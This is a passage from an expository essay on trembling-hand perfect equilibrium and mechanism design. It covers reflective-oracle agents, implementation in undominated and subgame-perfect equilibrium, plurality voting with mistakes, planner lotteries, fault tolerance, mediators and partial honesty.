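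Ordinary perfect equilibrium allows everyone to be inactive in both cases. We could justify this inactivity in the first case by assuming that high-cost players tremble much more often than low-cost players. Fudenberg and He's restriction rules out that assumption without making any tremble infinitely rarer than another. *Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2018), an earlier version of their work, reports simulations of this game with 20 learning agents in four roles, in which play always converged to a player-compatible equilibrium.

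The learning model supports only part of the theory. Fudenberg and He show that, under several ways of learning, more compatible players experiment more often. They don't show that other players will come to respond to these rare experiments as the equilibrium requires. To respond that way, a player would have to notice which groups experiment more, even though almost no one they meet is experimenting.

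### Ties among idealised AI agents

The same ties arise in attempts to define idealised AI agents that reason about one another. Gibbard gives a simple version with two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other and the other tries to avoid a match. Each robot can see the other's program, and neither can truly randomise. They can't both predict each other in time, because then the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match.

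*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction with an imaginary device called an oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether another program returns 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that other program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

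An agent can use this device to choose between actions 0 and 1. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the actions have expected utilities u₀ and u₁. The agent asks about a program that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

This probability is more than 1/2 when action 1 is better and less than 1/2 when action 0 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is more than 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle answers at random and the agent acts on that answer.

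Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. In matching pennies, the oracle must make each agent play heads half the time. In Ann and Ben's two-by-two game, one permitted oracle leads Ann to play Top and Ben to play Left, while another leads them to play Bottom and Right. The second oracle gives no false answers, because each agent is indifferent when the other makes the bad choice. Both agents maximise expected utility, but they may still get 0 when both could have had 1.

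Trembles would remove this freedom. Suppose the environment reverses each agent's action with probability 0.001. If Ben intends to choose Right, Ann's expected payoff is 0.000999 if she intends to choose Top and 0.000001 if she intends to choose Bottom. The oracle must therefore make her choose Top, and it must make Ben choose Left for the same reason.

A different kind of tremble appears in work on agents that judge an action by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had taken it. This expectation is undefined when an agent is certain that it won't take the action. *Two Notions of Best Response* therefore gives such actions an infinitesimal probability, which we can think of as extremely rare exploration. The agent has to allow for its own unexpected action, whereas in Selten's theory of simultaneous games Ann has to allow for Ben's.

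In online discussions of such agents, some participants object that exploration is a hack and that good decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand. They would rather rely on an agent's natural uncertainty before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any of its options. Others reply that standard methods for choosing repeatedly among uncertain rewards depend on exploration. The objectors accept exploration for repeated choices, where an experiment provides information for later rounds, but not for a single choice, where it only makes the expectations well defined.

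The objection is weaker against perfect equilibrium in its lexicographic form, which doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. In the two-by-two game, Ann will choose Top if she gives Left any probability, even if only because she hasn't finished working out what Ben will do. But such uncertainty doesn't always lead to the better equilibrium. In Myerson's game, if Ann expects Centre but gives Left and Right equal small probabilities, she will choose Middle.

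## Mechanisms that rely on weak dominance, perfection or robustness to mistakes

A mechanism designer can also use the cautious reasoning behind trembling-hand perfection. If players avoid weakly dominated strategies, the designer can remove a bad equilibrium by designing the mechanism so that this equilibrium requires some player to use such a strategy.

*Implementation with Near‐Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2003) gives an example in which a planner chooses among a, b and c. Ann ranks them c, a, b in both states. Ben ranks them a, b, c in state 1 and a, c, b in state 2. The planner wants a in state 1 and c in state 2. This rule isn't monotonic, because it switches from a to c even though a hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, so no mechanism can fully implement it in Nash equilibrium. But a mechanism can do so if players avoid weakly dominated strategies.

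| | Ben: Left | Ben: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Top | a | a |
| Ann: Bottom | b | c |

Ben's choice matters only if Ann picks Bottom. In state 1 he prefers b to c, so Right is weakly dominated. Ann expects Left and picks Top, which gives a. In state 2 Left is weakly dominated, so Ann expects Right and picks Bottom, which gives c. Top and Left also form a Nash equilibrium in state 2, but Ben's strategy in it is weakly dominated.

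An *undominated Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1991 that almost any social choice function can be implemented in this kind of equilibrium. With strict preferences and at least three players, the no-veto-power condition is sufficient.

Monotonicity is no longer necessary because the planner can use a change in how a player ranks two outcomes even when the rule drops a different outcome. In the example, the rule drops a, but Ben's ranking changes only between b and c. If he is certain that Ann will pick Top, this change doesn't affect his best responses. He still acts on it if he avoids weakly dominated strategies, so the planner can detect it while still delivering a for certain in state 1.

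Tomas Sjöström reached a similarly permissive result for trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in 1993. In the example, this concept agrees with undominated Nash equilibrium, as it does in all two-player games with simultaneous moves. If Ben thinks Ann may pick Bottom by mistake, he strictly prefers Right in state 2.

With more than two players, perfection can exclude more equilibria than weak dominance does. In a finite mechanism with simultaneous moves, this causes no trouble. At least one perfect equilibrium exists, and every perfect equilibrium is an undominated Nash equilibrium, so if all the undominated equilibria give the right outcome, the perfect ones do too. An infinite mechanism, however, may have no perfect equilibrium. Jain, Lombardi and Penta (2024) raise this problem in *Strategically Robust Implementation* for planners who may have assumed the wrong solution concept.

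### Jackson's endless chains of dominated strategies

Jackson pointed out in 1992 that infinite mechanisms can make weak dominance look far more powerful than it is. His example is a two-player mechanism that implements a rule contrary to both players' preferences. The following mechanism has the same flaw.

There are two outcomes, a and b. Ann either passes or names a whole number k, which may be negative. Ben names an outcome and may add a whole number j.

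| | Ben names only an outcome | Ben names an outcome and a number j |
|---|---|---|
| Ann passes | the outcome Ben named | the outcome Ben named |
| Ann names k | the outcome Ben did not name | a if j + k ≥ 0, otherwise b |

Suppose both players prefer a. For Ann, the number k + 1 weakly dominates k, because it gives a in every case where k does and in one more. Every number is therefore weakly dominated, but passing isn't, because it is her only way to get a when Ben names a alone.

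Ben's strategies fall in a similar way:

- Naming a alone is dominated by naming a with any number, which gives the same result if Ann passes and may give a if she doesn't.
- Naming a with the number j is dominated by naming a with j + 1.
- Naming b with a number is dominated by naming b alone, which gives a whenever Ann names a number.

Ben is left with only "b alone", because it is the only strategy that gives a against every number Ann might name. Ann passes, Ben names b, and they get b, although both prefer a. If both prefer b instead, the same argument with falling numbers leaves Ben with only "a alone", and they get a.

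We should not expect people to play this way. If Ben thinks Ann will pass, he can get *a* just by naming it. The theory excludes "*a*, with 5" because "*a*, with 6" is better, and "*a*, with 6" because "*a*, with 7" is better, but it never identifies a strategy that Ben could sensibly use instead. The argument relies on the lack of a best choice, as integer games do.

Jackson's remedy was to require *bounded* mechanisms, in which each dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated one. Every finite mechanism is bounded. From any dominated strategy, we can move to one that dominates it, then to one that dominates that, and so on. This sequence never repeats a strategy, so with finitely many strategies it must end at an undominated one.

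With bounded mechanisms, the planner can implement far fewer rules if the only assumption is that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. Jackson showed that such rules must be *strategy-resistant*. Suppose states θ and θ′ differ only in player i's preferences. Strategy-resistance requires that for every outcome b in F(θ′), there is an outcome a in F(θ) with

uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ).

If player i could make the rule respond to false preferences, each outcome it might select would be no better for i than at least one outcome it selects under the true preferences.

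To prove this, suppose a bounded mechanism implements F in undominated strategies. Some list of messages m, each undominated in θ′, produces b. Whether a strategy is dominated depends only on the preferences of the player who uses it, so the other players' messages in m are still undominated in θ. If player i's message is also undominated in θ, then F must select b in θ, and we can take a = b. Otherwise some undominated message dominates i's message in θ. If i switches to it while the others keep theirs, the outcome is at least as good for i as b. Every message is now undominated in θ, so F must select this outcome in θ.

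Ann and Ben's rule fails the test. Ann passes regardless of her preferences, and the mechanism gives the outcome Ben likes less. If his ranking were reversed, the rule would select his true favourite.

For a social choice function, strategy-resistance is the same as strategy-proofness, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Rules that can select several outcomes are less restricted. For example, the rule that selects every voter's favourite is strategy-resistant, because a voter who reports truthfully always has their favourite among the outcomes selected.

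The planner gains much more by combining weak dominance with Nash equilibrium, and doesn't need unbounded mechanisms to do so. Ann and Ben's two-by-two mechanism, for example, is finite. As Chung and Ely recount, Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava showed in 1994 that, even with two players, finite mechanisms can implement any social choice function in undominated Nash equilibrium in "separable" environments, where, roughly, the planner can punish one player without affecting the others. Sjöström also found a way to avoid integer games that year.

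### When players are slightly unsure of the state

Finite mechanisms have another weakness. In the two-by-two mechanism, the planner relies on Ben to avoid Left in state 2. Suppose the two states are equally likely and Ann always knows the true state, but in state 1 Ben mistakenly observes state 2 with probability 0.001. When he observes state 2, he therefore thinks there is about a 0.1% chance that the state is 1 and that he prefers b to c.

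Left is now undominated. If Ann picks Bottom only in state 1, Ben's choice matters only in the state where he prefers b, so Left is strictly better. Ann doesn't have to be likely to play this way, because one case in which Left does better is enough. Ann always picking Top and Ben always picking Left is therefore an undominated equilibrium, and the planner gets a in state 2 instead of c. This holds even if Ben's chance of a mistaken observation is one in a billion.

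Chung and Ely prove that this happens with every mechanism for a non-monotonic function when preferences are strict. Suppose f selects a in state θ and something else in θ′, although a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. The messages that produce a in θ are still a Nash equilibrium in θ′, so the mechanism must exclude them there by making them weakly dominated for some players. Now suppose each of those players occasionally observes θ′ when the state is θ and everyone else observes θ. The player's equilibrium message is undominated in θ, so for each alternative message, there is something the others might do in θ against which the equilibrium message does better. A player who observes θ′ can imagine the others doing this when they observe θ and keeping to the equilibrium when they observe θ′. The equilibrium message is then undominated, so the mechanism no longer excludes the bad equilibrium.

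A planner who wants protection against all such doubts can therefore implement only monotonic functions. With three or more players, slightly stronger versions of Maskin's two conditions suffice, though the proof again uses an integer game.

The argument requires Ben to be unsure of his own preferences. If players always know their own preferences and are unsure only of other people's, a weakly dominated strategy stays weakly dominated. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for contracts than for elections. Chung and Ely give the example of an employer whose future profit depends on an employee's effort. The employee may know slightly better than the employer what that profit will be, and therefore how willing the employer should be to take risks.

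Trembles can weaken the objection too. If Ann is about as likely to pick Bottom by mistake in either state, Ben should still choose Right when he observes state 2, because he is 99.9% sure that he prefers c. If the gap between b and c matters equally to Ben in both states, Left is justified only if Ann's mistakes are about a thousand times as common in state 1 as in state 2. Selten's definition permits such a difference, but a planner may reasonably dismiss it.

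### Mechanisms with several stages

The planner can also implement non-monotonic rules by letting players move in turn. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that almost any rule can be implemented in *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires players to choose optimally at every stage, including stages they don't expect to reach. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with a good worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer and nothing to the seller. The buyer and seller know which value is correct, but a court doesn't. The planner wants the buyer to pay exactly that value.

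1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If not, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says "low". After a challenge, buying at 6 gives the buyer 8, while the coin toss is worth 7, so the buyer buys. The seller challenges because doing so brings 15 instead of 10. After the fine, the lie leaves the buyer with −1, whereas honesty gives 0. If the good is worth 10, buying at 6 gives the buyer 4 and the coin toss is worth 5, so the buyer would refuse and the seller doesn't challenge.

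Now suppose the buyer and seller each see a slightly unreliable signal of the value, and the buyer's is much more accurate. If the buyer were always honest, a seller who heard "low" would conclude that the buyer had seen a low signal. In one case that Aghion and colleagues analyse, the values are equally likely and the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time. After hearing "low", the seller would be 99.5% sure that the good was worth 10, even if her own signal was high. She wouldn't challenge, so a buyer with a high signal could say "low" and save 4. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues also rule out equilibria in which lies become rare as the signals improve.

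With other small errors, the mechanism has an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Suppose that when the two signals disagree, the low one is usually right. A challenged buyer could take the challenge as a sign that the seller saw a low signal, and would then refuse to pay 6. The seller expects this and accepts 10. Nobody challenges in equilibrium, so the buyer's interpretation depends on assuming that sellers tremble into challenging much more often after a low signal than after a high one.

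Aghion and colleagues generalise this second result to every finite mechanism with stages. Any such mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium must also have a bad Nash equilibrium, which depends on somebody choosing badly at a stage nobody reaches. Small doubts about the state can make that choice reasonable.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that players typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so a planner needn't worry about every possible doubt. This is a fair criticism of the general theorem, but it doesn't show that players will be honest in the buyer–seller mechanism, because honesty fails there precisely when the buyer knows more than the seller about the good's value to the buyer.

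Economists still use subgame-perfect mechanisms where Nash equilibrium is not enough. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, one player proposes a set of policies. The other either picks from it or proposes another set, at least as large, from which the first must pick. Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, and Caesar, who proposes first, wants a low number while Bibulus wants a high one. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to v, Bibulus can take v or counter with everything from 1 − v to 1, from which Caesar would pick 1 − v. Bibulus accepts v if it is at least 1/2, so Caesar offers everything from 0 to 1/2 and Bibulus picks 1/2. The planner doesn't need to know either player's preferences, but Bibulus has to know what Caesar would choose.

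Another response to doubt is to ask for less than full implementation. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2022) considers two investigators who can each pay to find out whether a defendant is guilty. The obvious scheme rewards them for giving the same report, but if there is even a small chance that one is strongly biased towards acquittal, the other may report "innocent" to match. The first, even if unbiased, may then do the same, and this reasoning can continue until neither investigates.

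The proposed mechanism convicts only if both investigators report "guilty", and it pays them more for agreeing on "guilty" than on "innocent". An equilibrium in which verdicts are nearly always correct then survives rare biases of any kind and trembles in the reports. This is only partial implementation. If learning the state is costly and the investigators don't personally care about it, every finite mechanism also has an equilibrium in which nobody investigates. In that case, no finite mechanism can even virtually implement a rule that depends on the state.

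### Trembles in plurality elections

A planner might prefer to keep a familiar voting rule and hope that the possibility of mistakes makes people vote sincerely. This works with two candidates. *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, by Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues, examines elections with more than two. In its model, a voter who makes a mistake is equally likely to vote for any of the unintended candidates, and a random draw settles ties.

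Suppose three voters all value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, and everyone intends to vote for b. If one of the other two votes for a by mistake, a voter who switches to a makes a win and gains 0.1. If the mistake is a vote for c, switching to a creates a three-way tie worth about 0.63, whereas voting for b would have given 0.9. The two mistakes are equally likely, so each voter does better to stay with b, and all three voting for their second choice is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

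Obraztsova and colleagues show that a unanimous vote for a second choice can survive only when the number of voters is odd. When it is even, the smallest number of mistakes that can make one vote matter does so only if they are all votes for the same rival, so anyone who prefers some rival should switch to it.

Votes that aren't unanimous can produce much worse results. Suppose 100 voters all rank a first, b second and c third, while 97 prefer d to e and 3 prefer e to d. In one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, d wins by 97 votes to 3 and nobody votes for a, b or c.

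Suppose a voter intends to vote for d, and of the other 99 voters, 96 intend to vote for d and three for e. If 47 of the 96 vote for e by mistake, e leads by 50 to 49, and the voter's vote for d forces a tie. A vote for a could help only after at least 48 mistakes. When mistakes become very rare, 47 of them are far more likely than 48, so the voter concentrates on preventing e from winning. The three supporters of e reason in the same way.

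Perfect equilibrium compares the probabilities of rare events and ignores how small they all are, so a voter's decision can depend on the chance of 47 identical mistakes, which it clearly should not. The example follows a general theorem of Obraztsova and colleagues: if a majority prefers one candidate to another and at least three voters have the opposite preference, the first candidate can win a two-way race between them in equilibrium. So nearly every candidate can win in a large electorate.

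Weak dominance doesn't help much here either. A vote for d isn't weakly dominated, because it is the best vote when d and e are tied and no other candidate is close. With three or more candidates, a planner who wants sincere votes needs more than the assumption that voters allow for mistakes.

### Players who choose almost rationally

Perfect equilibrium assumes that players respond perfectly to even the smallest chance of a mistake. Tumennasan (2011), in *To Err is Human*, studies players who also make mistakes in working out their own best responses. He uses the *logit* model, in which a player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to

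exp(λ × expected payoff).

Players make fewer mistakes when λ is larger, and mistakes that reduce their payoffs more are rarer. Everyone knows that the others choose this way. The planner wants the right outcomes in the limit as λ grows without bound.

This limit can bring back equilibria that weak dominance excludes. Ann and Ben's two-by-two mechanism gives an example in state 2, where the planner wants c. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for c, 0.6 for a and 0 for b, Ben's are 1 for a, 0.5 for c and 0 for b, and λ = 100. If Ben picks each column about half the time, Ann expects 0.6 from Top and 0.5 from Bottom, so she picks Bottom with a probability of about 0.00005. Right is then better for Ben by only about 0.00002, so he chooses it 50.06% of the time. These choices therefore form an equilibrium in which the planner almost always gets a.

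As λ rises, Ben becomes more sensitive to small differences, but Ann's mistakes, which were supposed to break his tie, disappear so much faster that he still chooses almost at random.

Strict Nash equilibria always survive in this model. Tumennasan therefore looks at mechanisms that deliver each desired outcome through a strict equilibrium, and finds that the rule must satisfy two conditions:

- *Quasimonotonicity*: if the rule drops an outcome, some player must now like another outcome at least as much, having liked it strictly less before.
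- *No worst alternative*: the rule never selects anyone's worst outcome.

Both conditions follow from strictness. The first is necessary because a strict equilibrium stays strict unless some deviation stops being harmful. The second is necessary because every deviation from a strict equilibrium must harm the player who makes it, which is impossible if that player is already getting their worst outcome. With at least three players, the two conditions are also sufficient if each player's worst outcomes are the same in every state. The second condition is easy to meet when the planner can take goods or money away from people, but it excludes most voting rules, since an election winner is often somebody's last choice.

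### Players who may do anything

In 2002, Kfir Eliaz considered more serious failures. Up to k players may be *faulty* and do anything, while the others are rational but don't know who is faulty. In a *fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response no matter what up to k of the others do. The outcome must also be one that the rule selects, even after k faults.

When k is 1, the planner must ignore a lone dissenter, who may simply be faulty, but can still respond to two. Suppose everybody tells the same lie and Alice would gain by exposing it. She can't do so alone, but she can if someone else also dissents. Fault-tolerant equilibrium requires her strategy to be best in that case too, so the lie isn't an equilibrium.

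A social choice function must still be monotonic to be implementable in Eliaz's sense. If the planner delivers a in state θ after any k faults, a player who makes one further deviation chooses between a and some other outcome. If a falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes, the player still has no reason to deviate, and the old equilibrium survives. Rules that select several outcomes are less constrained, because a fault may lead from one desired outcome to another. Gavan and Penta (2023) note in *Safe Implementation* that the planner can sometimes implement a rule in Eliaz's sense when Nash implementation is impossible.

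Gavan and Penta keep ordinary Nash equilibrium but relax the requirement on outcomes after a mistake. For each state, the planner specifies a set of *acceptable* outcomes that includes the desired ones. The mechanism must fully implement the rule and also produce an acceptable outcome whenever up to k players depart from an equilibrium.

This limits the threats and rewards the planner can use. In their example, a competition authority regulates three firms, each with a monopoly in its own country. It can keep the status quo, open the markets, or let the indebted firm 3 go bankrupt and divide its market and debts between firms 1 and 2.

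| | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms 1 and 2 | status quo, open, bankruptcy | open, status quo, bankruptcy | bankruptcy, status quo, open |
| Firm 3 | status quo, bankruptcy, open | status quo, open, bankruptcy | status quo, open, bankruptcy |
| Authority wants | status quo | open markets | open markets |

The authority can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium. If demand is high and all three firms claim that it is low, the authority can let firm 3 go bankrupt to reward firm 1 or 2 for exposing the lie. But suppose bankruptcy is politically acceptable only when demand is high. The authority then cannot offer this reward, because a firm could trigger a bankruptcy by mistake when demand is low. Without the reward, no firm has a reason to expose the lie, because all three prefer the status quo to open markets in both states. The authority therefore has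 to choose the same outcome whether demand is low or high.

The general condition strengthens Maskin's monotonicity. A safe rule may drop an outcome only if some player has come to prefer another outcome to it, and that other outcome was *acceptable in the original state*. If the planner makes the list of acceptable outcomes as short as the mechanism allows, the list must obey a similar condition. Every acceptable outcome must remain acceptable unless a selected outcome has fallen relative to an acceptable one in some player's ranking.

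If only the desired outcome is acceptable, the planner can implement nothing but constant functions. No single player can then change the outcome, so the messages that form an equilibrium in one state form an equilibrium in every state. Eliaz avoids this result by using a stronger equilibrium concept.

The planner can often come very close to perfect safety when outcomes are divisible. Gavan and Penta study economies where preferences satisfy a standard single-crossing condition, which means roughly that the players' willingness to trade one good for another changes in a consistent direction across states. They show that any social choice function can be implemented in these economies so that mistakes by fewer than half the players move the allocation by an arbitrarily small amount. This is possible because small changes in what a player receives are enough to reveal the state. A planner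 choosing among candidates or fuels cannot make such small changes without using lotteries.

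## The planner's lottery and the player's mistake compared

Suppose three voters all vote for b, although a is worth 1 to each of them and b is worth 0. Either kind of small probability gives each voter a reason to switch to a. If each of the other two voters votes for a by mistake with probability 0.01, they split with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and the third vote then decides the election. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but the planner follows the majority only with probability 0.99 and otherwise enacts the option on a randomly drawn ballot, each ballot is drawn with probability 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. A voter who switches from b to a therefore gains 0.0198 on average in the first case and 0.0033 in the second.

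Mistakes give the larger gain here, but the lottery depends less on what the voter believes. Let π be the probability that a voter gives to a split between the other two, and let q be the probability of a random draw. Under ordinary majority voting, a vote for a is better than a vote for b by π. With the lottery, it is better by

(1 − q)π + q/3.

Trembles work by making π positive. The lottery adds q/3 even for a voter who is certain that π is zero, so it makes a vote for b strictly rather than only weakly dominated.

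When the voters disagree, the planner's lottery can enact the minority's choice. If two voters prefer a and one prefers b, honest voting is still strictly best for each of them, but the draw, when it is used, picks the b ballot one time in three. The planner therefore enacts b with probability 0.0033, or about once in 300 elections. When all three prefer a, every ballot names a and the draw makes no difference.

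Real mistakes at the same rate would do more damage. If each voter in the two-to-one case marked the wrong box 1% of the time, b would win with probability 0.0197, about once in 51 elections. These losses don't affect whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

### A main payoff and a small second term

Both methods fit the same formula. (This comparison is an inference from the two definitions, not a result from the literature.) Fix a belief about what the other players intend to do, and write an agent's expected payoff from strategy s as

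U(s) = (1 − δ)u(s) + δr(s).

Here u(s) is the payoff when nothing unusual happens, δ is the small probability that something does, and r(s) is the expected payoff in that case. With the lottery, the unusual event is the random draw, so δ is 0.01. With mistakes, the unusual event is that at least one of the other two voters errs, so δ is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. A voter who expects the others to vote for b faces these payoffs.

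| | Main payoff u | r when the planner draws a ballot | r when somebody errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote a | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Vote b | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

The 0.005 is there because both of the others may err, in which case a wins without the third voter's help.

Now suppose the agent has finitely many strategies and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let g be the gap in u between the best strategies and the next best. As with trembles, the agent never gives up a strategy with the highest u if

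δ < g/(1 + g).

A best-response agent maximises the main payoff, u, first. Among strategies that tie for the highest u, the first term of U is the same, so the agent picks the one with the highest r. It needs no separate tie-breaking rule because it makes this choice by maximising U. If two of these strategies also tie for the highest r, the tie remains.

The gap g depends on the agent's belief. A player who thinks a lie has one chance in a thousand of changing the result may have a g of only 0.001, and a 1% lottery can then outweigh the main payoff instead of just settling a tie. Núñez and Pivato's random check on voters relies on this. Trembles can't outweigh the main payoff because they get only "infinitesimal weight", as Blume and Meier (2019) put it in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*.

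### What a small lottery cannot outweigh

*Plurality Mechanisms, Virtual Implementation, and Condorcet-Decisiveness* (Matsushima 2002) gives a more general form of the two-option lottery. Each of n players names a state, and with probability 1 − ε the planner applies its rule to the state that most of them name. With probability ε/n for each player, the planner instead gives a lottery that suits that player's preferences in the state they named. Matsushima assumes that every player's preferences differ between states, so naming a false state always brings a player a worse lottery.

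If three or more players all name the same false state, each would get the same main payoff by telling the truth, so the second term leads each of them to do so. But suppose two of three players prefer the outcome the rule selects in some false state, and both name that state while the third tells the truth. If either switched to the truth, the planner would select the outcome they like less. A bonus of weight ε/3 is too small to make up for that, so they keep lying.

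Matsushima shows that the mechanism therefore works for rules that are *Condorcet-decisive*. In every state, such a rule picks an outcome that a majority likes at least as much as any other outcome the rule could select. With an odd number of players, the mechanism works only for these rules. The result covers equilibria in which nobody randomises. It is much narrower than the virtual implementation theorem, but each player makes only one announcement, and the planner needs no integer game or long form.

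The way the planner breaks ties also matters. When two states get equally many votes, Matsushima's planner follows the lowest-numbered player who named one of them. Tossing a coin instead can bring back a bad equilibrium. Suppose four players all like a best, players 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and players 3 and 4 prefer c to b. Players 1 and 2 name a false state in which the rule selects b, and players 3 and 4 name one in which it selects c. The planner tosses a coin between b and c. If player 1 switches to the truth, c has two votes and wins outright. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for first, second and third place, player 1's payoff falls from about 0.25 to about 0. The other players would lose just as much by switching, so nobody does, and they don't get a even though they all like it best.

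With the fixed order, the planner breaks the tie in favor of player 1's report and selects b. Player 3 can't prevent this whatever she names, so she tells the truth to get the better lottery, and the false reports are no longer an equilibrium.

### Control, belief and the limit

A planner chooses q and can announce it, but nobody chooses how often other people make mistakes or which mistakes they make. If the other two voters always made their mistakes together, they would never split, and the third voter would still be indifferent.

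The difference grows with the number of voters. Suppose 101 voters all prefer a but intend to vote for b. With q = 0.01, the lottery gives each of them a gain of 0.01/101, or about 0.0001, from switching. Without the lottery, switching changes the result only if exactly 50 of the other 100 voters err. If each errs independently with probability 0.01, the chance of this is about 6 × 10⁻⁷². Both gains are strict, and the theory treats them alike, but it is hard to believe anyone would change their vote for the smaller one.

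The lottery works only if voters care about a gain of 0.0033 and trust the planner to hold the draw, but they may believe anything about one another. Trembling-hand reasoning requires a voter to have some doubt about the others. A best-response agent that is certain the others will vote for b is still indifferent, and may vote for b too. The lottery gives such an agent a reason to change its vote, while Selten's definition only rules the agent out.

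More complicated rules can require much more reasoning, as in Abreu and Matsushima's long form. One participant in an online discussion of that mechanism and of auctions blamed "excessively iterated removal of dominated strategies" for poor results, and half-jokingly suggested that we need a theory of "trembling brain equilibrium". The remark points to errors of reasoning, which Tumennasan models and Selten leaves out. If a player has a 1% chance of making a reasoning error in each round of deletion, the chance of getting through 101 rounds without one is about 36%, compared with 99% for the single round that the three-voter lottery needs.

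The two methods rely on the same mathematical fact but treat the limit differently. For every positive q, the only equilibrium among the three voters is for all of them to vote for a. At q = 0, the four other equilibria of majority voting return, including the unanimous vote for b. The set of equilibria changes in the same way when the probability of a mistake reaches zero. Selten uses the limit of the equilibria as the prediction for a game without mistakes, so his theory predicts a for certain. A planner has to hold the election at a particular q, and setting it to zero removes the incentive the lottery gave the voters, however they would have voted at q = 0.001.

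### A mediator that makes the mistakes

A planner could also introduce mistakes deliberately, by misreading each of the three ballots with probability 0.01. A voter who expected the others to vote for b would then gain 0.0194 by voting for a, without having to assume that other voters make mistakes. In the two-to-one case, b would win with probability 0.0197. A random draw with q = 0.06 gives about the same gain and about the same probability that b wins in the two-to-one case, but it never enacts b when all the voters choose a.

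In *Trembling mechanisms*, Correia-da-Silva deliberately introduces mistakes to control what people conclude from a refusal. One firm, the principal, offers a rival a choice of collusive agreements. Only the rival knows its costs. If it refuses, the two firms compete, and how hard the principal competes depends on what it concludes from the refusal.

Suppose the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, the principal has no costs, and the rival's cost per unit is either 0 or 3. After a refusal, both firms choose their output at the same time. The principal produces 4 if it thinks the rival has no costs, and a rival with no costs then also produces 4 and earns 16. If the principal thinks the rival's cost is 3, it expects less competition and produces 5. The best output for a rival with no costs is then 3.5, which earns it 12.25. The principal could therefore pay an efficient rival less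 to cooperate if it could commit to believing that only inefficient firms refuse.

In an equilibrium where nobody refuses, the usual rules for updating beliefs don't determine what the principal should think after a refusal. The principal might hold the convenient belief that the refusing firm is inefficient, but many refinements of equilibrium would rule out that belief as implausible, since an inefficient firm may have the least to gain by refusing.

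The mediator solves this by faking refusals. When a rival picks the agreement meant for an inefficient firm, the mediator occasionally tells the principal that the rival has refused, and the deal is cancelled. A genuine refusal would produce the same message, but none occur in equilibrium, so the principal is right to conclude that a rival reported as refusing is inefficient. The probability of a fake can be very small because, as Correia-da-Silva points out, any positive probability is infinitely greater than the zero probability of a genuine refusal.

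This combines parts of both methods. As with trembles, the small probability shapes beliefs about an event that shouldn't happen. But a designer controls the probability, and the bad outcome really occurs, since some inefficient firms that accepted the deal lose it. The fakes also make the agreement for inefficient firms slightly less attractive. The scheme still works if each type strictly prefers its own agreement, because the mediator can make the fakes rare enough to preserve that preference.

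When there are several rivals, the mediator can also decide which mistakes are rarest, whereas Myerson had to argue that some are much rarer than others. The mediator might fake a refusal with a small probability when every rival claims to be inefficient, and with a far smaller probability when all but one do. A firm that has claimed to be inefficient will then conclude from a refusal that all the others are almost certainly inefficient.

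The scheme works only if the rival can't prove that its refusal was genuine. The principal also needs the mediator only if it can't bind itself to punish a refusal, because otherwise it could threaten the harshest penalty. Correia-da-Silva considers only equilibria in which every rival accepts, and genuine refusals could change what the principal infers. Suppose the two types are equally likely, the mediator fakes a refusal for 0.1% of inefficient rivals, and 1% of efficient rivals really do refuse. After a refusal, the principal should then be 91% sure that its rival is efficient, which is the opposite of what it wanted to believe.

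### Players who would rather not lie for nothing

A slight preference for honesty settles the three-voter example without lotteries or mistakes, so the planner never has to enact an unwanted outcome. If the ballot asks which option a voter prefers, and the other two have both chosen b, a voter who prefers a and dislikes pointless lies still answers a.

In *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, Ortner (2015) combines this motive, a version of partial honesty, with a simple mechanism. The planner asks everyone to report the state. If more than half report the same one, the planner applies the rule to that state. Otherwise, the planner chooses a fixed fallback, which needn't be a bad outcome.

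Honesty alone doesn't make this mechanism work, for the same reason that Matsushima's lottery fails with many rules. Suppose three of five players name a false state because they prefer the outcome there, and the other two tell the truth. Because each of the three is decisive, lying affects their payoff, so they keep lying.

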